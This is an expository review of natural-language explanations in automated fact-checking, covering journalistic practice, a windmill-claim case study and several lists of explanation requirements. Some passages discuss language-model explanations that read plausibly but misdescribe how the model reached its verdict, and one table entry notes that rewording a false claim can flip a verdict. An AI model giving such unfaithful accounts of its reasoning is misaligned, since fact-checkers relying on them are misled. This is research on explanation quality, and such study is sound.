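# Natural-language explanations for automated fact-checking: what they must contain and which requirements they meet

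## Automated fact-checking and the explanations attached to its verdicts

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim about the world is true. A system takes a claim, finds relevant documents (the evidence) and returns a verdict, such as "true", "false", "misleading" or "not enough evidence". Many systems also return an explanation, which gives reasons for the verdict in ordinary prose. Researchers develop these systems largely to help professional fact-checkers, whose organisations cannot keep up with the volume of false material online. Fact-checkers have been wary of the results, partly because a verdict alone gives them nothing to examine.

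### The four steps

*Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025), an interview study with ten professional fact-checkers, divides fact-checking into four steps that are much the same for people and machines. A human fact-checker chooses a claim, searches for evidence, reaches a verdict and writes up the result.

An automated system starts with claim detection, scanning social media posts, news articles or political debates for statements that can be checked. It may rank them by how fast they are spreading or how much harm they could do. Evidence retrieval comes next, usually through a standard search engine. Warren and colleagues consider this a weak point of current systems, because such engines rank pages by relevance to the query rather than by how much they help decide whether a claim is true. A model then predicts the verdict by comparing the claim with the retrieved documents.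 Some datasets label claims only as true or false, others use a six-point scale, and others use three labels, one of which means that the evidence is inconclusive. Finally, the system produces an explanation of its verdict.

Research on automated fact-checking was slow to take up explanations. Kotonya and Toni (2020) surveyed the field in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* and found plenty of work on accuracy but few systems that gave reasons for their verdicts. Of the twelve datasets they compared, only their own contained written explanations. The organisers of CheckThat!, a recurring competition for fact-checking software, did not add a task on writing full articles until 2026. In that task, described in *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026), entrants receive the claim, the verdict and the evidence, and must write an article with citations. The task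 is hard even with the verdict and evidence supplied. In the organisers' earlier evaluations, articles by language models fell well short of those by experts, especially in building an argument from the evidence to the verdict.

Large language models have changed the third step, verdict prediction, the most. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) traces this step from hand-written rules through specialised neural networks to general language models. Typically, one such model now takes the claim and the retrieved documents together and returns a verdict. It can therefore draw on both the documents and what it memorised in training, and its output does not necessarily show which of them determined the verdict.

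### How journalists explain a verdict

Journalists were attaching reasons to verdicts long before software did, and their habits are the obvious model for an automated explanation. PolitiFact, an American site that rates political statements, has published its rules. Adair (2013), in *Principles of PolitiFact*, describes six ratings that run from True down to Pants on Fire, a label for claims that are both inaccurate and ridiculous. Three of the principles behind the ratings recur in the research on automated explanation:

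- Wording: the checkers look at exactly what the speaker said, including any word that softens the statement.
- Context: they consider what came before and after, the question that prompted the remark, and the point the speaker was trying to make.
- Timing: they judge the statement by the information available when the speaker made it.

PolitiFact also puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim. It checks each part of a compound statement separately, then gives the whole statement a single rating. A writer drafts the article and recommends a rating, but a panel of at least three editors decides. Each article lists its sources so that readers can judge the ruling for themselves.

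Kotonya and Toni liken these principles to the desirable properties that computer scientists list for machine explanations. The likeness is partial, because PolitiFact's rules are about how editors choose a rating. They constrain the article only indirectly, since an article could hardly justify a rating that depended on the context of a remark if it ignored that context.

Full Fact, a British charity, does not rate claims on a scale. Since 2015 it has placed a short statement of the claim at the top of each check, followed by a conclusion in words. Its *Frequently asked questions* explains that ratings can be reductive, and that a claim is often missing vital context rather than simply true or false. A written conclusion can include some of that context, but Full Fact (2018), in a review of its first thousand conclusions, noted that a summary must be accurate and fair, and that both get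 harder as it gets shorter. Each conclusion must also make sense without the article, because Google shows some of them in search results and the charity turns them into images for social media and feeds them into its own software.

### Forms of machine explanation

Automated fact-checking systems explain their verdicts in several forms, only some of which resemble what a journalist writes. The oldest form is highlighting, in which the system marks the words or passages in the evidence that counted most towards the verdict. It often identifies them using attention weights, the numbers inside a neural network that set how strongly it uses each part of a text. A second form is a set of logical rules that led to the verdict from facts in a knowledge base, which is a store of structured facts. A third is a summary that condenses the evidence into a few sentences, either by copying its most important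 sentences or by composing new ones.

The fourth form is free text, a rationale in the model's own words that may contain information not in the input. Sun (2026) calls this a natural language explanation in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Language models have made this form easy to produce, and it is the main subject here. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text that a model generates before its answer, is closely related. It was originally meant to improve the answer, but people now also read it as an explanation.

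The older forms of explanation depend on material that may not exist. Rules need a knowledge base that covers the claim. Warren and colleagues point out that many summary systems condense an article a fact-checker has already written, so they have nothing to summarize when a claim is new.

Kotonya and Toni distinguish interpretability from explainability, which people often conflate. They define interpretability as a model's ability to provide a mechanism for analysing, and perhaps visualising, its decision-making. The result may mean nothing to a person without technical training, and they give attention weights as an example. Explainability is the ability to provide a rationale for a decision. Their example is a system that checks claims against a knowledge base and provides the full set of rules it used. They consider interpretations necessary but not sufficient for readable explanations.

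In the rule-based example, the rules are both an argument that the claim is false, which a reader can follow and dispute, and the procedure the system used to reach its verdict. When a language model writes a free-text explanation, nothing guarantees that the argument matches the procedure.

### The windmill claim

In 2009 the earth scientist David Hughes asked how long a windmill must run before it has generated more energy than it took to build. He wrote that this could take three years or less at a good site, but that at a poor one it might never happen and the windmill "could spin until it falls apart" first. A meme later quoted the final remark without the sentences about good and poor sites, and attributed it to Thomas Homer-Dixon, who had edited the book containing Hughes's passage.

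Fact-checkers examined different claims in the meme. Full Fact's *Overblown* (2019) restates the claim as saying that turbines can never generate as much energy as went into them and calls it incorrect. In its conclusion, Full Fact concedes that the claim might hold for badly placed turbines but cites studies that found turbines quickly make up the energy. One, a 2010 analysis of fifty earlier studies, put the average turbine's lifetime output at 20 times the energy that went into it. PolitiFact's check, *No, a professor didn't say a windmill will 'never generate'* (Putterman, 2019), also explains the missing context, but rates the attribution False because Homer-Dixon had not made the statement.

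*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used the sentence as one of eight claims in an experiment on how people decide whether to rely on an AI system's verdict. The claim appeared without the meme or the professor's name. Participants could open two evidence documents, from which the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Evidence 1 is an extract from Putterman's article, including the headline. Evidence 2 is a single sentence, the verdict line of Science Feedback's *Meme image falsely claims wind turbines produce less energy*, according to which analysis does not show that building a turbine takes more energy than it yields over its working life. Both documents come from finished fact-checks, so the system could work from professionals' conclusions, which is much easier than checking a new claim.

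The system, a mid-sized open language model, returned "false" with a certainty of 31%. Warren and colleagues derived this figure from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels true, false and not enough information, so it does not mean a 31% probability that the claim is false. If the scale runs from 0% for a perfectly even spread to 100% when one label has all the probability, a model that gave "false" a probability of 70%, and the other two labels 20% and 10%, would score only 27%.

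Each participant saw one of three texts beneath the verdict. The plainest merely repeated the verdict and the percentage.

The second, the verdict explanation, makes three numbered points: the claim comes from a misrepresented quotation that leaves out important context; a well-placed windmill can generate as much energy as was invested in it in three years or less, which contradicts the claim; and Evidence 2 confirms that turbines produce more energy than was invested in them. A reader who knows nothing about wind power would learn something from this explanation. But it presents Putterman's paraphrase of Hughes as the original quotation, and it treats the claim as being about all windmills, although the claim is only about what a windmill *could* do. It also says that Evidence 2 confirms a net gain, when Evidence 2 says only that analysis does not show a net loss. The studies cited by Full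 Fact do show a net gain.

The third text, the uncertainty explanation, addresses the percentage. It lists three fragments of Evidence 1 and whether each raised or lowered the system's certainty. PolitiFact's headline, which contradicts the claim, raised the certainty that the claim is false. The words "never generate", which match the claim, lowered that certainty. So did the phrase "expended to", which resembles "invested in building". The first two fragments come from the same headline, so one sentence both raised and lowered the certainty.

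The case is awkward under PolitiFact's principles because the claim's wording and its context support different verdicts. On wording alone, "could" makes the claim modest, and Hughes's own reasoning supports it for a badly placed turbine. But the meme drops everything about sites, so most readers would take the claim to be about windmills in general, and read that way it is false. The verdict depends on which reading the checker adopts, and none of the three texts mentions the choice.

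### Arguing for a verdict and reporting on a model

When a fact-checking system labels a claim false, a reader who asks why may want to know why the claim is false or why the model labelled it false. Answers to both questions are called explanations and may cite the same passages, but they are correct under different conditions. An explanation of why the claim is false is an argument from evidence, so the evidence must be sound and the conclusion must follow from it. An explanation of the model's output must name what actually influenced the model, even if that was a bad reason to call the claim false.

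An explanation can argue well for a verdict and still misdescribe how the model reached it. Suppose the model had learned from its training data that wind turbines repay their energy within months, and would have returned "false" whatever the two documents contained. A careful paragraph on Evidence 1 and Evidence 2 could still make a fair case against the claim, but it would be wrong as an account of the model. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* that language models often do keep their verdict after the sentences they cited for it are removed.

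Conversely, an explanation can accurately report a model's poor reason for a verdict, as the uncertainty explanation may do. Its first point is wrong. It says that PolitiFact's headline contradicts the claim, but the headline denies that a certain professor said something, and a statement can be true whether or not he said it. Yet the model may well have treated the "No" at the start of the headline as a contradiction. If so, the explanation is accurate about the model's reasoning, and it is useful because it gives readers grounds to distrust the verdict, even though "false" is defensible on other evidence.

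In journalism, the distinction between justifying a verdict and describing how it was reached seldom comes up. A PolitiFact article presents the case for a rating, but a panel of editors who did not write the article decides the rating. Nobody expects the article to record each editor's reasoning. Readers can check the case against the listed sources, and that is enough for them. Someone deciding whether to trust software on the next hundred claims also needs to know how it reaches its verdicts, because a model that was right for a bad reason may be wrong on claims where the same reason leads to a false answer.

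A single text often mixes report and argument. Both of the longer windmill texts open with a sentence about which parts of the evidence had "the most impact" on the system. Warren and colleagues edited the texts where necessary so that every text of each type began with its standard opening. For the verdict explanation, they had prompted the model, with three worked examples, to justify its verdict by referring to the evidence. That procedure does not measure impact, and the text after the opening is an argument about windmills. The opening of the uncertainty explanation is better supported, because the method first identifies pairs of passages that influence the model's certainty and then has the model write about them.

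Sun distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's underlying reasoning, plausibility is how coherent and understandable it appears to people, and utility is how far it helps them reach a goal, such as a correct decision. None of these is the same as being a good argument. A plausible explanation can misuse its evidence, as the verdict explanation does with Evidence 2, and a faithful one can describe faulty reasoning by the model. Argument quality and faithfulness also need different checks. A reader can assess the argument with only the claim and the documents, but checking faithfulness requires examining the model itself or changing its input and observing what happens to the verdict.

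## Functional, operational and user requirements for explanations

Researchers want machine explanations to have other properties besides faithfulness, plausibility and utility. Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach collected many of these in a list that grew from ten items in 2019 to thirty-six in 2020. They wrote it for machine learning in general, and their usual example is a bank's loan decision. Kotonya and Toni later adapted part of the list to fact-checking, changing some of the definitions.

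### From ten properties to thirty-six

*Desiderata for Interpretability* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) lists ten properties that an explanation should have, most of them described in a single line. The list began as a way to compare counterfactual explanations, which name a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have granted the loan had they earned £10,000 more. Sokol and Flach argued that their own method for producing counterfactuals met all ten requirements, but left tests with people for later.

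The following year, Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, drew on a survey of the technical and social-science literature to expand the list into a form. A developer fills it in for an explanation method, much as a food company fills in a nutrition label, or uses it as a checklist while designing one. The entries fall into five groups:

- Functional requirements (F1 to F9) apply to the method. They cover the tasks and models it works with, whether it explains data, a whole model or a single prediction, and how much computing it needs.
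- Operational requirements (O1 to O10) apply to its deployment: the medium, the audience, the purpose, how users interact with it, and what information each explanation draws on.
- Usability requirements (U1 to U11) apply to the explanation as its recipient sees it.
- Safety requirements (S1 to S4) apply to the risks, such as an explanation that gives away private training data, changes from run to run or omits its sources of uncertainty.
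- Validation requirements (V1 and V2) apply to the testing, whether with people or by computer experiment.

A reader who has only the explanation can judge whether it is short or clear, but would have to ask the developer about most of the other requirements.

Sokol and Flach filled in a sheet for LIME, a popular method that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs. They report that LIME ignores chronology, coherence and novelty, that nobody can personalise its output, and that its explanations may change from one run to the next because it samples at random. Used this way, the sheet is for reporting a method's properties, good or bad. But Sokol and Flach also make the much stronger demand that every method should aim to satisfy all the usability requirements, and by their own account LIME fails most of them.

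### What the usability requirements mean

Soundness (U1), which Sun calls faithfulness, is how truthfully an explanation represents the model. When the explanation is itself a simple model that approximates a complex one, as with LIME, a developer can measure soundness by comparing the two models' outputs.

The 2019 paper defined completeness (U2) as how far an explanation covers the whole system, but the 2020 paper redefined it as how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that prompted it. One measure of this is support, the proportion of cases to which the explanation applies. If the advice about earning £10,000 more held for 120 of a bank's 1,000 applicants, its support would be 12%.

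People tend to overgeneralise, so an applicant may pass the advice on to a friend for whom it is wrong. To prevent this, contextfullness (U3, in the papers' spelling) requires an explanation to state the conditions under which it holds. In the 2019 example, the extra £10,000 secures the loan provided that the applicant keeps the same job and does not change their mortgage. Contextfullness also covers how much each factor mattered, which the order of a list rarely shows.

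Two requirements concern the choice of reasons. Actionability (U5) favours reasons that the recipient can do something about. A rejected applicant can pay off an existing loan before reapplying but cannot change their age. Chronology (U6) favours recent causes. Suppose an applicant has three loans and paying off any one would be enough for approval. Sokol and Flach hold that people find the most recent loan the most natural reason for the refusal, even though all three contributed equally.

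The remaining requirements depend on the recipient. Coherence (U7) means agreement with what the recipient already knows and believes, not logical agreement between an explanation and its verdict. Novelty (U8) means telling the recipient something they did not know or expect. Complexity (U9) should suit the recipient's knowledge and be low by default. For example, a patient should hear about symptoms before biochemistry. Parsimony (U11) means filling the most gaps in the recipient's understanding with the fewest arguments.

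Personalisation (U10) means adjusting the explanation to what the reader knows and expects. Coherence and novelty both depend on it, since a system with no information about its reader cannot predict what will surprise them. Sokol and Flach call it the hardest requirement to satisfy. Interactiveness (U4) can get around this difficulty by letting readers direct the explanation, for instance by asking for more detail or for a reason that involves a particular factor.

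*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) tried this out with Glass-Box, a loan system that answers spoken or typed questions. Users played one of ten fictional applicants and could ask why the system had refused the loan, why it had done so despite some fact, or what would happen if a detail changed. Six people with a background in AI and eleven visitors to a research festival gave feedback. Many said the personalised answers gave them information that the default explanation had not. Their most common worry was that they could not argue with the system or convince it that it was wrong. This evidence is weak because the feedback was informal, came from people who had chosen to try the device, and did not measure what they understood. The complaint would still apply to fact-checking, since people who disagree with a verdict will often want to dispute it.

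### Grice's maxims

Sokol and Flach connect four of the usability requirements to the philosopher H. P. Grice's theory of conversation. Grice argued in 1975 that people can communicate because they cooperate, each contributing what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He broke this principle down into four maxims, which Hong and Roth (2026) summarise in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Quantity means giving as much information as the conversation needs and no more. Quality means saying nothing that one believes false or lacks evidence for. Relation means being relevant, and manner means being clear and orderly.

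Sokol and Flach pair Grice's maxim of quantity with parsimony, quality with soundness, relation with personalisation, and manner with contextfullness. Two of these pairings are loose. The maxim of quantity has two parts, as *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) sets out. The first, to be "as informative as is required", sets a lower limit on how much to say, and the second sets an upper limit. Parsimony captures only the upper limit, so the maxim already contains a conflict that Sokol and Flach's list spreads over separate items.

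Pairing quality with soundness works for loan decisions but not for fact-checks. When a bank explains a refusal, it describes its own model, so a statement that is true to the model is true. A fact-check also makes claims about the world. The verdict explanation of the windmill claim breaks the maxim of quality when it treats Evidence 2 as confirming a net energy gain, regardless of how the model reached its verdict. The uncertainty explanation may be sound and still be wrong about PolitiFact's headline. A developer who entered "sound" on the fact sheet would not have disclosed either error.

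### A fact sheet for a fact-checking system

The form predates the general-purpose language models that now write explanations, so filling it in for one is a fair test of how general it is. Suppose a system searches the web for documents about a claim, passes them to a language model with the claim, and obtains a verdict followed by a paragraph of explanation. Its intended users are professional fact-checkers. A shortened sheet might look like this:

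| Requirement | Entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Target (F3) | A single prediction: the verdict on one claim | Direct |
| Scope (F4) | Local: this claim only | Direct |
| Relation to the model (F7) | One language model produces both verdict and explanation | Needs reinterpretation |
| Feature types (F8) | Free text, with no numerical or categorical columns | Hardly applies |
| Audience (O6) | Fact-checkers, who can weigh sources but may know little about machine learning | Direct |
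| Provenance (O10) | The retrieved documents, plus an unknown contribution from training data | Direct |
| Soundness (U1) | Unknown: no second model exists whose outputs a developer could compare | Needs reinterpretation |
| Completeness (U2) | Unknown: claims do not form a set of comparable cases | Needs reinterpretation |
| Contextfullness (U3) | The text should state which reading of the claim it adopts | Direct |
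| Interactiveness (U4) | Follow-up questions in a chat window | Direct |
| Actionability (U5) | The reader can open the documents but cannot make the claim true | Needs reinterpretation |
| Chronology (U6) | Dates of the claim and of each document | Needs reinterpretation |
| Coherence, novelty, personalisation (U7, U8, U10) | None: the system knows nothing about the reader | Direct |
| Parsimony (U11) | A length limit in the prompt | Direct |
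| Information leakage (S1) | No numerical thresholds to give away | Hardly applies |
| Misuse (S2) | Someone could reword a false claim until the verdict changes | Direct |
| Invariance (S3) | A second run may find other documents or produce another text | Direct |
| User studies (V1) | Fact-checkers judging real claims with and without the explanation | Direct |

Target, scope, audience and provenance apply to fact-checking with little difficulty. Provenance is more useful here than it is for loans because it requires the developer to acknowledge that the cited documents may not be the only source of the verdict. The target entry can cause a misunderstanding, though, because the form offers only data, models and predictions as targets, not the claim itself. A developer who enters "prediction" has promised a report on the model, but a fact-checker may well expect an argument about the claim.

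The explanation's relation to the model is also hard to classify. Sokol and Flach distinguish ante-hoc methods, in which the same model predicts and explains, from post-hoc methods, which use a separate model to explain. By that definition the system is ante-hoc, which would exempt it from the soundness requirement, even though nothing ensures that its explanation reflects how it reached the verdict. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, have since described the distinction as vague.

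The items that fit fact-checking worst assume a table in which each row is a case and each column is a feature, such as income or age. Feature types have no obvious counterpart in a web page, and neither does the main example of information leakage, in which the advice "had you been older than 25" reveals the exact age at which a bank's model changes its answer. Support, the measure of completeness, also assumes a table because it counts the rows to which an explanation applies.

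The idea behind completeness still applies without the table. An explanation should teach the reader something that holds for other claims, and one can test this by asking the reader to predict what the system will do next. Hong and Roth did this by showing people a model's answer to a general-knowledge question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and asking them to guess its answer to a variant, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. People guessed more accurately when they could also read the model's explanation. Language models acting as judges also improved, by an average of about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one, which already guessed fairly well without the explanation. For the windmill claim, a reader could try to predict the verdict on a version that mentions only badly placed turbines. If the explanation does not help with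 that prediction, it is incomplete in Sokol and Flach's 2020 sense, however well it covers the original claim.

Completeness could also mean covering everything relevant to the claim being checked, which is probably how a fact-checker would understand the word. An explanation might be complete in this sense, addressing every part of the windmill claim, without telling the reader how the system treats clipped quotations in general.

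Actionability needs the most rethinking. The rejected applicant wants a different outcome and can work towards it. A reader of a fact-check cannot change the verdict, but can open a source, look for a missing document or decide not to share a post. Counterfactuals may still be useful if they change the claim's wording. An explanation could show that the verdict would have been different if the claim had been limited to poor sites, so the reader would see exactly which omission mattered.

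A preference for recent causes makes sense when the latest loan decided the outcome, but it can be misleading when applied to evidence. It would favour the newest document, which may postdate the statement, and relying on it would then violate PolitiFact's principle on timing.

### Conflicts within the list

Sokol and Flach acknowledge that a method often cannot satisfy all of their requirements at once and that the importance of each requirement varies with the application. Parsimony and completeness conflict most plainly. In the 2019 loan example, the conditions about the job and the mortgage double the length of the sentence, but without them the advice is easier to misapply, though easier to remember. Glass-Box had the same problem in practice. Some of its answers turned into long monologues, mostly because it repeated conditions the user had already set. Sokol and Flach respond that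 an explanation should be as short as possible but "not shorter than necessary", which is sensible but leaves open how much is necessary. For the windmill claim, the condition about sites is surely necessary, because omitting it made the meme misleading.

Novelty conflicts with coherence because new information may contradict what the reader believes. This is normal in fact-checking, since explaining why a claim is false means contradicting anyone who believes it. A system that put coherence first would confirm believers' false beliefs. Sokol and Flach avoid this by adding that an explanation should be consistent only with the reader's correct beliefs. A workable compromise is to start from something both sides accept and introduce new information only on the point in dispute. For someone who doubts wind power, an explanation could start with the fact that building a turbine takes a lot of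 energy, then give the time a well-placed one needs to generate that much.

Soundness can conflict with completeness when a simple account covers many cases but gets some details of the model wrong. Sokol and Flach cite an experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues which suggests that completeness should then take priority, and later work by other researchers who think the choice depends on the application. Kulesza's experiment was about music recommendations, where a wrong detail does the listener very little harm, so it is a weak basis for accepting inaccurate explanations in fact-checking.

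Soundness can also conflict with readability. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on software for spotting fake reviews, describes the choice as one between accurate but unusable accounts of a model and readable stories only loosely connected to it. Language models make such stories very easy to produce, and the stories would score well on a checklist that covered parsimony, low complexity and coherence but not soundness.

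Openness also creates security risks. Every Glass-Box answer revealed part of the underlying model, so a user could have reconstructed the model by asking enough questions. The risk is different in fact-checking, where the list of influential phrases in the windmill claim's uncertainty explanation helps readers spot bad reasoning but could also help a propagandist find a wording that passes.

### Criticism and shorter lists

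The list's main weakness is that, like similar lists, it doesn't provide specific measures, as one of its creators has since pointed out in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024). The 2024 paper proposes testing the parts of an explanation system separately, using computation for the component that extracts information from the model and user studies for the way the system presents it. The 2020 paper had already argued that even an informal discussion of a vague property is better than none. That holds for a form that a developer fills in honestly, but it is less convincing when someone wants to know which of two systems explains better.

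Measures are scarcest for explanations in prose. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed ways to measure explanation quality without human participants, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Only two groups had any published use with natural-language explanations, although the reviewers thought another fifteen could be adapted. They also reduced the requirements to seven: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations), consistency (repeated runs agree) and efficiency. Novelty, chronology, interactiveness and personalisation are not among them. A list restricted to what a computer can measure will leave out requirements that depend on the reader, which may be the ones that matter most for fact-checking.

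Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers keep producing new explanation methods before settling what an explanation should achieve and how to test it. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. By this classification, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched theirs on 88% of those they checked by hand. In a separate survey, 15 of 34 researchers and practitioners said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

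Their argument about completeness applies directly to Sokol and Flach. A heat map may correctly mark a lesion on a breast scan and still be useless to a radiologist who has already found it and needs to know what to do next. How much an explanation must cover therefore depends on the task, and a general definition cannot settle it. Similarly, an explanation that merely summarises the two windmill documents is useless to a fact-checker who has already read them. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose, among other remedies, a five-point checklist for papers on explainability. Most of the points require tests: claims that an experiment could refute, a clear check of faithfulness, and evaluation with users in the intended setting.

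Other researchers have tried to make requirements easier to apply. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, offer a scoresheet because they find existing transparency standards too general to specify what a system must explain. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, match an application's needs to suitable methods using three dimensions: source, depth and scope. Developers interviewed for *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) complained that the explainability requirements they received were vaguely worded, lacked test criteria and gave too little detail. Several items on Sokol and Flach's list would draw the same complaints if developers received them unchanged. For example, "as simple as possible" includes no criterion that a programmer could test.

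*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as information that helps a representative member of a target group understand a particular thing, in a given context and for a given goal. Anyone who uses the definition has to specify each of these elements. For the windmill claim, the group might be fact-checkers and the goal might be to decide whether to publish. The developer would have to choose whether the explanation should help them understand the claim's falsity or the model's output.

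## Eight properties proposed for fact-checking explanations

To compare fact-checking systems' explanations, Kotonya and Toni listed eight properties that an explanation should have. They borrowed seven from Sokol and Flach and added impartiality, drawing on journalism research. The borrowed properties kept their names, but the meanings of several changed so much that an explanation could satisfy one definition and fail the other.

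| Property | Sokol and Flach | Kotonya and Toni |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Gives reasons the recipient can act on to get a different outcome | Corrects the claim or shows which parts are wrong |
| Causal | The developer discloses whether the explanation comes from a causal model | Comes from a full causal model linking inputs to verdict |
| Coherent | Agrees with what the recipient already knows | The same in principle, but the use of rules in practice |
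| Context-full | States the conditions under which it holds | Appears together with the claim |
| Interactive | Lets the recipient control and question it | Lets the reader give feedback to the system |
| Impartial | Not on the list | Is free from the influence of biased evidence |
| Parsimonious | Fills the most gaps with the fewest arguments | Gives all the information needed with little redundancy |
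| Chronological | Prefers recent causes | Respects when someone made the claim and what was known then |

Six of the seven borrowed properties are on the ten-item list in Sokol and Flach's 2019 paper, the only one of their papers that Kotonya and Toni cite. The seventh, causality, appears instead among the operational requirements in the 2020 fact sheets. Under that requirement, developers should warn users not to read explanations as causal, because most are not. Kotonya and Toni's version is far more demanding, since a system that disclosed its lack of a causal model would still fail.

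### From loan decisions to claims

Kotonya and Toni changed the chronology property most, replacing the preference for recent causes with PolitiFact's principle that a verdict should rest on the information available when the claim was made. If a minister says in March that unemployment has fallen, and the statistics office revises its figures in June to show a rise, the verdict should still rest on the figures available in March. The explanation therefore needs to give the date of the claim and of each piece of evidence.

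Even then, the date of a claim can be hard to determine. Hughes wrote his sentence about windmills in 2009, but fact-checkers were checking the meme in 2019. Full Fact relied partly on a 2010 analysis, which is admissible only if the claim dates from the meme. Kotonya and Toni's definition does not specify which date to use.

Kotonya and Toni made context-fullness much easier to satisfy. In the loan example, the property originally required the bank to add that its advice held only if the applicant kept the same job. Kotonya and Toni ask that readers be able to understand an explanation's context fully, but they accept any explanation that appears alongside the claim or other input. The explanation of the windmill verdict would pass their test because participants saw it beneath the claim, but it would fail the original test because it never states that the verdict depends on reading the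 claim as one about windmills in general. PolitiFact's principle uses context in a different sense, to mean what came before and after a remark. Kotonya and Toni reproduce that principle but do not include it in the property, although missing context of this kind made the meme misleading.

Sokol and Flach define coherence as agreement with the reader's beliefs. They add a basic requirement, the same for every reader, that an explanation should respect universal laws, such as the order of the numbers. Kotonya and Toni repeat both ideas, but when they assessed systems, they counted an explanation as coherent if it showed that certain rules were satisfied. They did not consider the reader's beliefs, perhaps because nobody can determine those from the design of a program.

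The new version of actionability suits fact-checking better than the original, because someone who has read a false claim can replace it with an accurate one. For the windmill claim, the correction might be that a windmill at a poor site may never generate as much energy as it took to build, but one at a good site can do so within three years. *FinGrAct* (2025) later offered a way to score actionability, and *CAAFC* (2026) presented a system designed to be both actionable and chronological.

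Kotonya and Toni define impartiality in one place as whether an explanation attempts to highlight or mitigate bias in the evidence, and in another as whether that bias has influenced the explanation. An explanation that quotes a partisan article and labels it as partisan satisfies the first definition. One that paraphrases the same article in neutral words may satisfy neither, because it hides the bias without removing its influence.

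### Soundness and completeness

Sokol and Flach treat soundness and completeness as the two measures of how well an explanation represents a model. Kotonya and Toni omit both without saying why. They also omit novelty and complexity, but this matters less, because an explanation that tells readers nothing new is only unhelpful, whereas one that misdescribes the model can lead them to trust the model on claims it will get wrong.

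Of the eight properties, only causality constrains how an explanation relates to the model. A well-argued explanation could satisfy the other seven even if the model had ignored the evidence. Kotonya and Toni knew that researchers were debating this issue, since they cite two papers that disagree about whether attention weights explain a network's output. Yet none of their properties penalizes a system for highlighting words that did not affect its output.

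Kotonya and Toni's definition of parsimony requires "all information needed", which is completeness in the everyday sense of covering what is relevant. The eight properties omit the 2020 sense of completeness, in which an explanation should also hold for other cases.

*Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2024) later restored novelty and complexity, bringing the list to ten. It also replaced context-fullness with completeness, meaning that an explanation must be valid in its full context. It does not list soundness separately, and it treats faithfulness as part of coherence, which it defines as consistency between the explanation and the verdict. Faithfulness therefore no longer tests whether the explanation matches the model's reasoning.

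### The audit of ten systems

Kotonya and Toni used their list to assess ten systems published between 2017 and 2020. Six explained their verdicts by highlighting parts of the input, two used logical rules and two used summaries. All ten explained individual verdicts rather than the model as a whole, and none explained the earlier steps, such as why a system had retrieved one document over another.

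| Property | Systems credited | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Context-fullness | 10 | The explanation appears with the claim or other input |
| Parsimony | 7 | The output consists of rules, words or word clouds, or the developers tested for redundancy |
| Coherence | 3 | The system uses rules, or its developers defined measures of coherence |
| Interactiveness | 2 | Users can give feedback or explore the analysis |
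| Impartiality | 2 | The output consists of structured facts rather than text |
| Actionability | 0 | No system offers corrections |
| Causality | 0 | No system uses a causal model |
| Chronology | 0 | No system considers it |

The counts are now mainly of historical interest, because the systems predate the general-purpose language models that write most explanations today. The counts also show only whether a system's design addressed a property at all. Kotonya and Toni said they had not judged how effectively it did so.

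The audit is uneven even as a record of what designers had considered. Its standard for context-fullness is so low that all ten systems meet it. Its standard for actionability is much stricter. Kotonya and Toni judge that none of the systems is actionable because none includes corrections, yet their definition also mentions pointing to credible sources that counter the claim. One of the ten, described in *Where the Truth Lies* (Popat, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2017), does roughly that. Given the claim that solar panels drain the sun's energy, it returns "false" with a passage from a source it rates as reliable, which explains that panels do not suck up sunlight and that solar energy, unlike fossil fuel, is not finite. Someone who believed the claim would learn from this what is wrong with it.

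Kotonya and Toni write that none of the ten systems explicitly considers impartiality. They see the two rule-based systems as a step in the right direction because these output triples, which are bare statements consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. Triples leave no room for loaded adjectives, but an explanation can still be biased by which triples it includes.

Besides, one of the two systems, *ExFaKT* (Gad-Elrab, Stepanova and colleagues, 2019), also outputs text. It explains a statement by listing facts that imply it. If a fact was not already in its knowledge base, it quotes the sentence where it found that fact. To explain the statement that Scott Fitzgerald influenced Richard Yates, it quotes a line in which Yates calls *The Great Gatsby* the most nourishing novel he had read. The quotation is relevant, but it is an opinion presented as evidence, which is one of the forms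 of bias that Kotonya and Toni describe.

The system of Popat and colleagues receives no credit for impartiality, although it searches the articles it retrieves for subjective and biased words and treats them as a sign that the claim is less credible. It also revises its verdict daily as new articles appear, and could classify claims with about 80% accuracy within five days of their first appearance on the web. There is a case for withholding credit for chronology, because updating a verdict is different from judging a claim by what was known when someone made it, but the designers clearly considered time.

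### Whether coherence requires determinism

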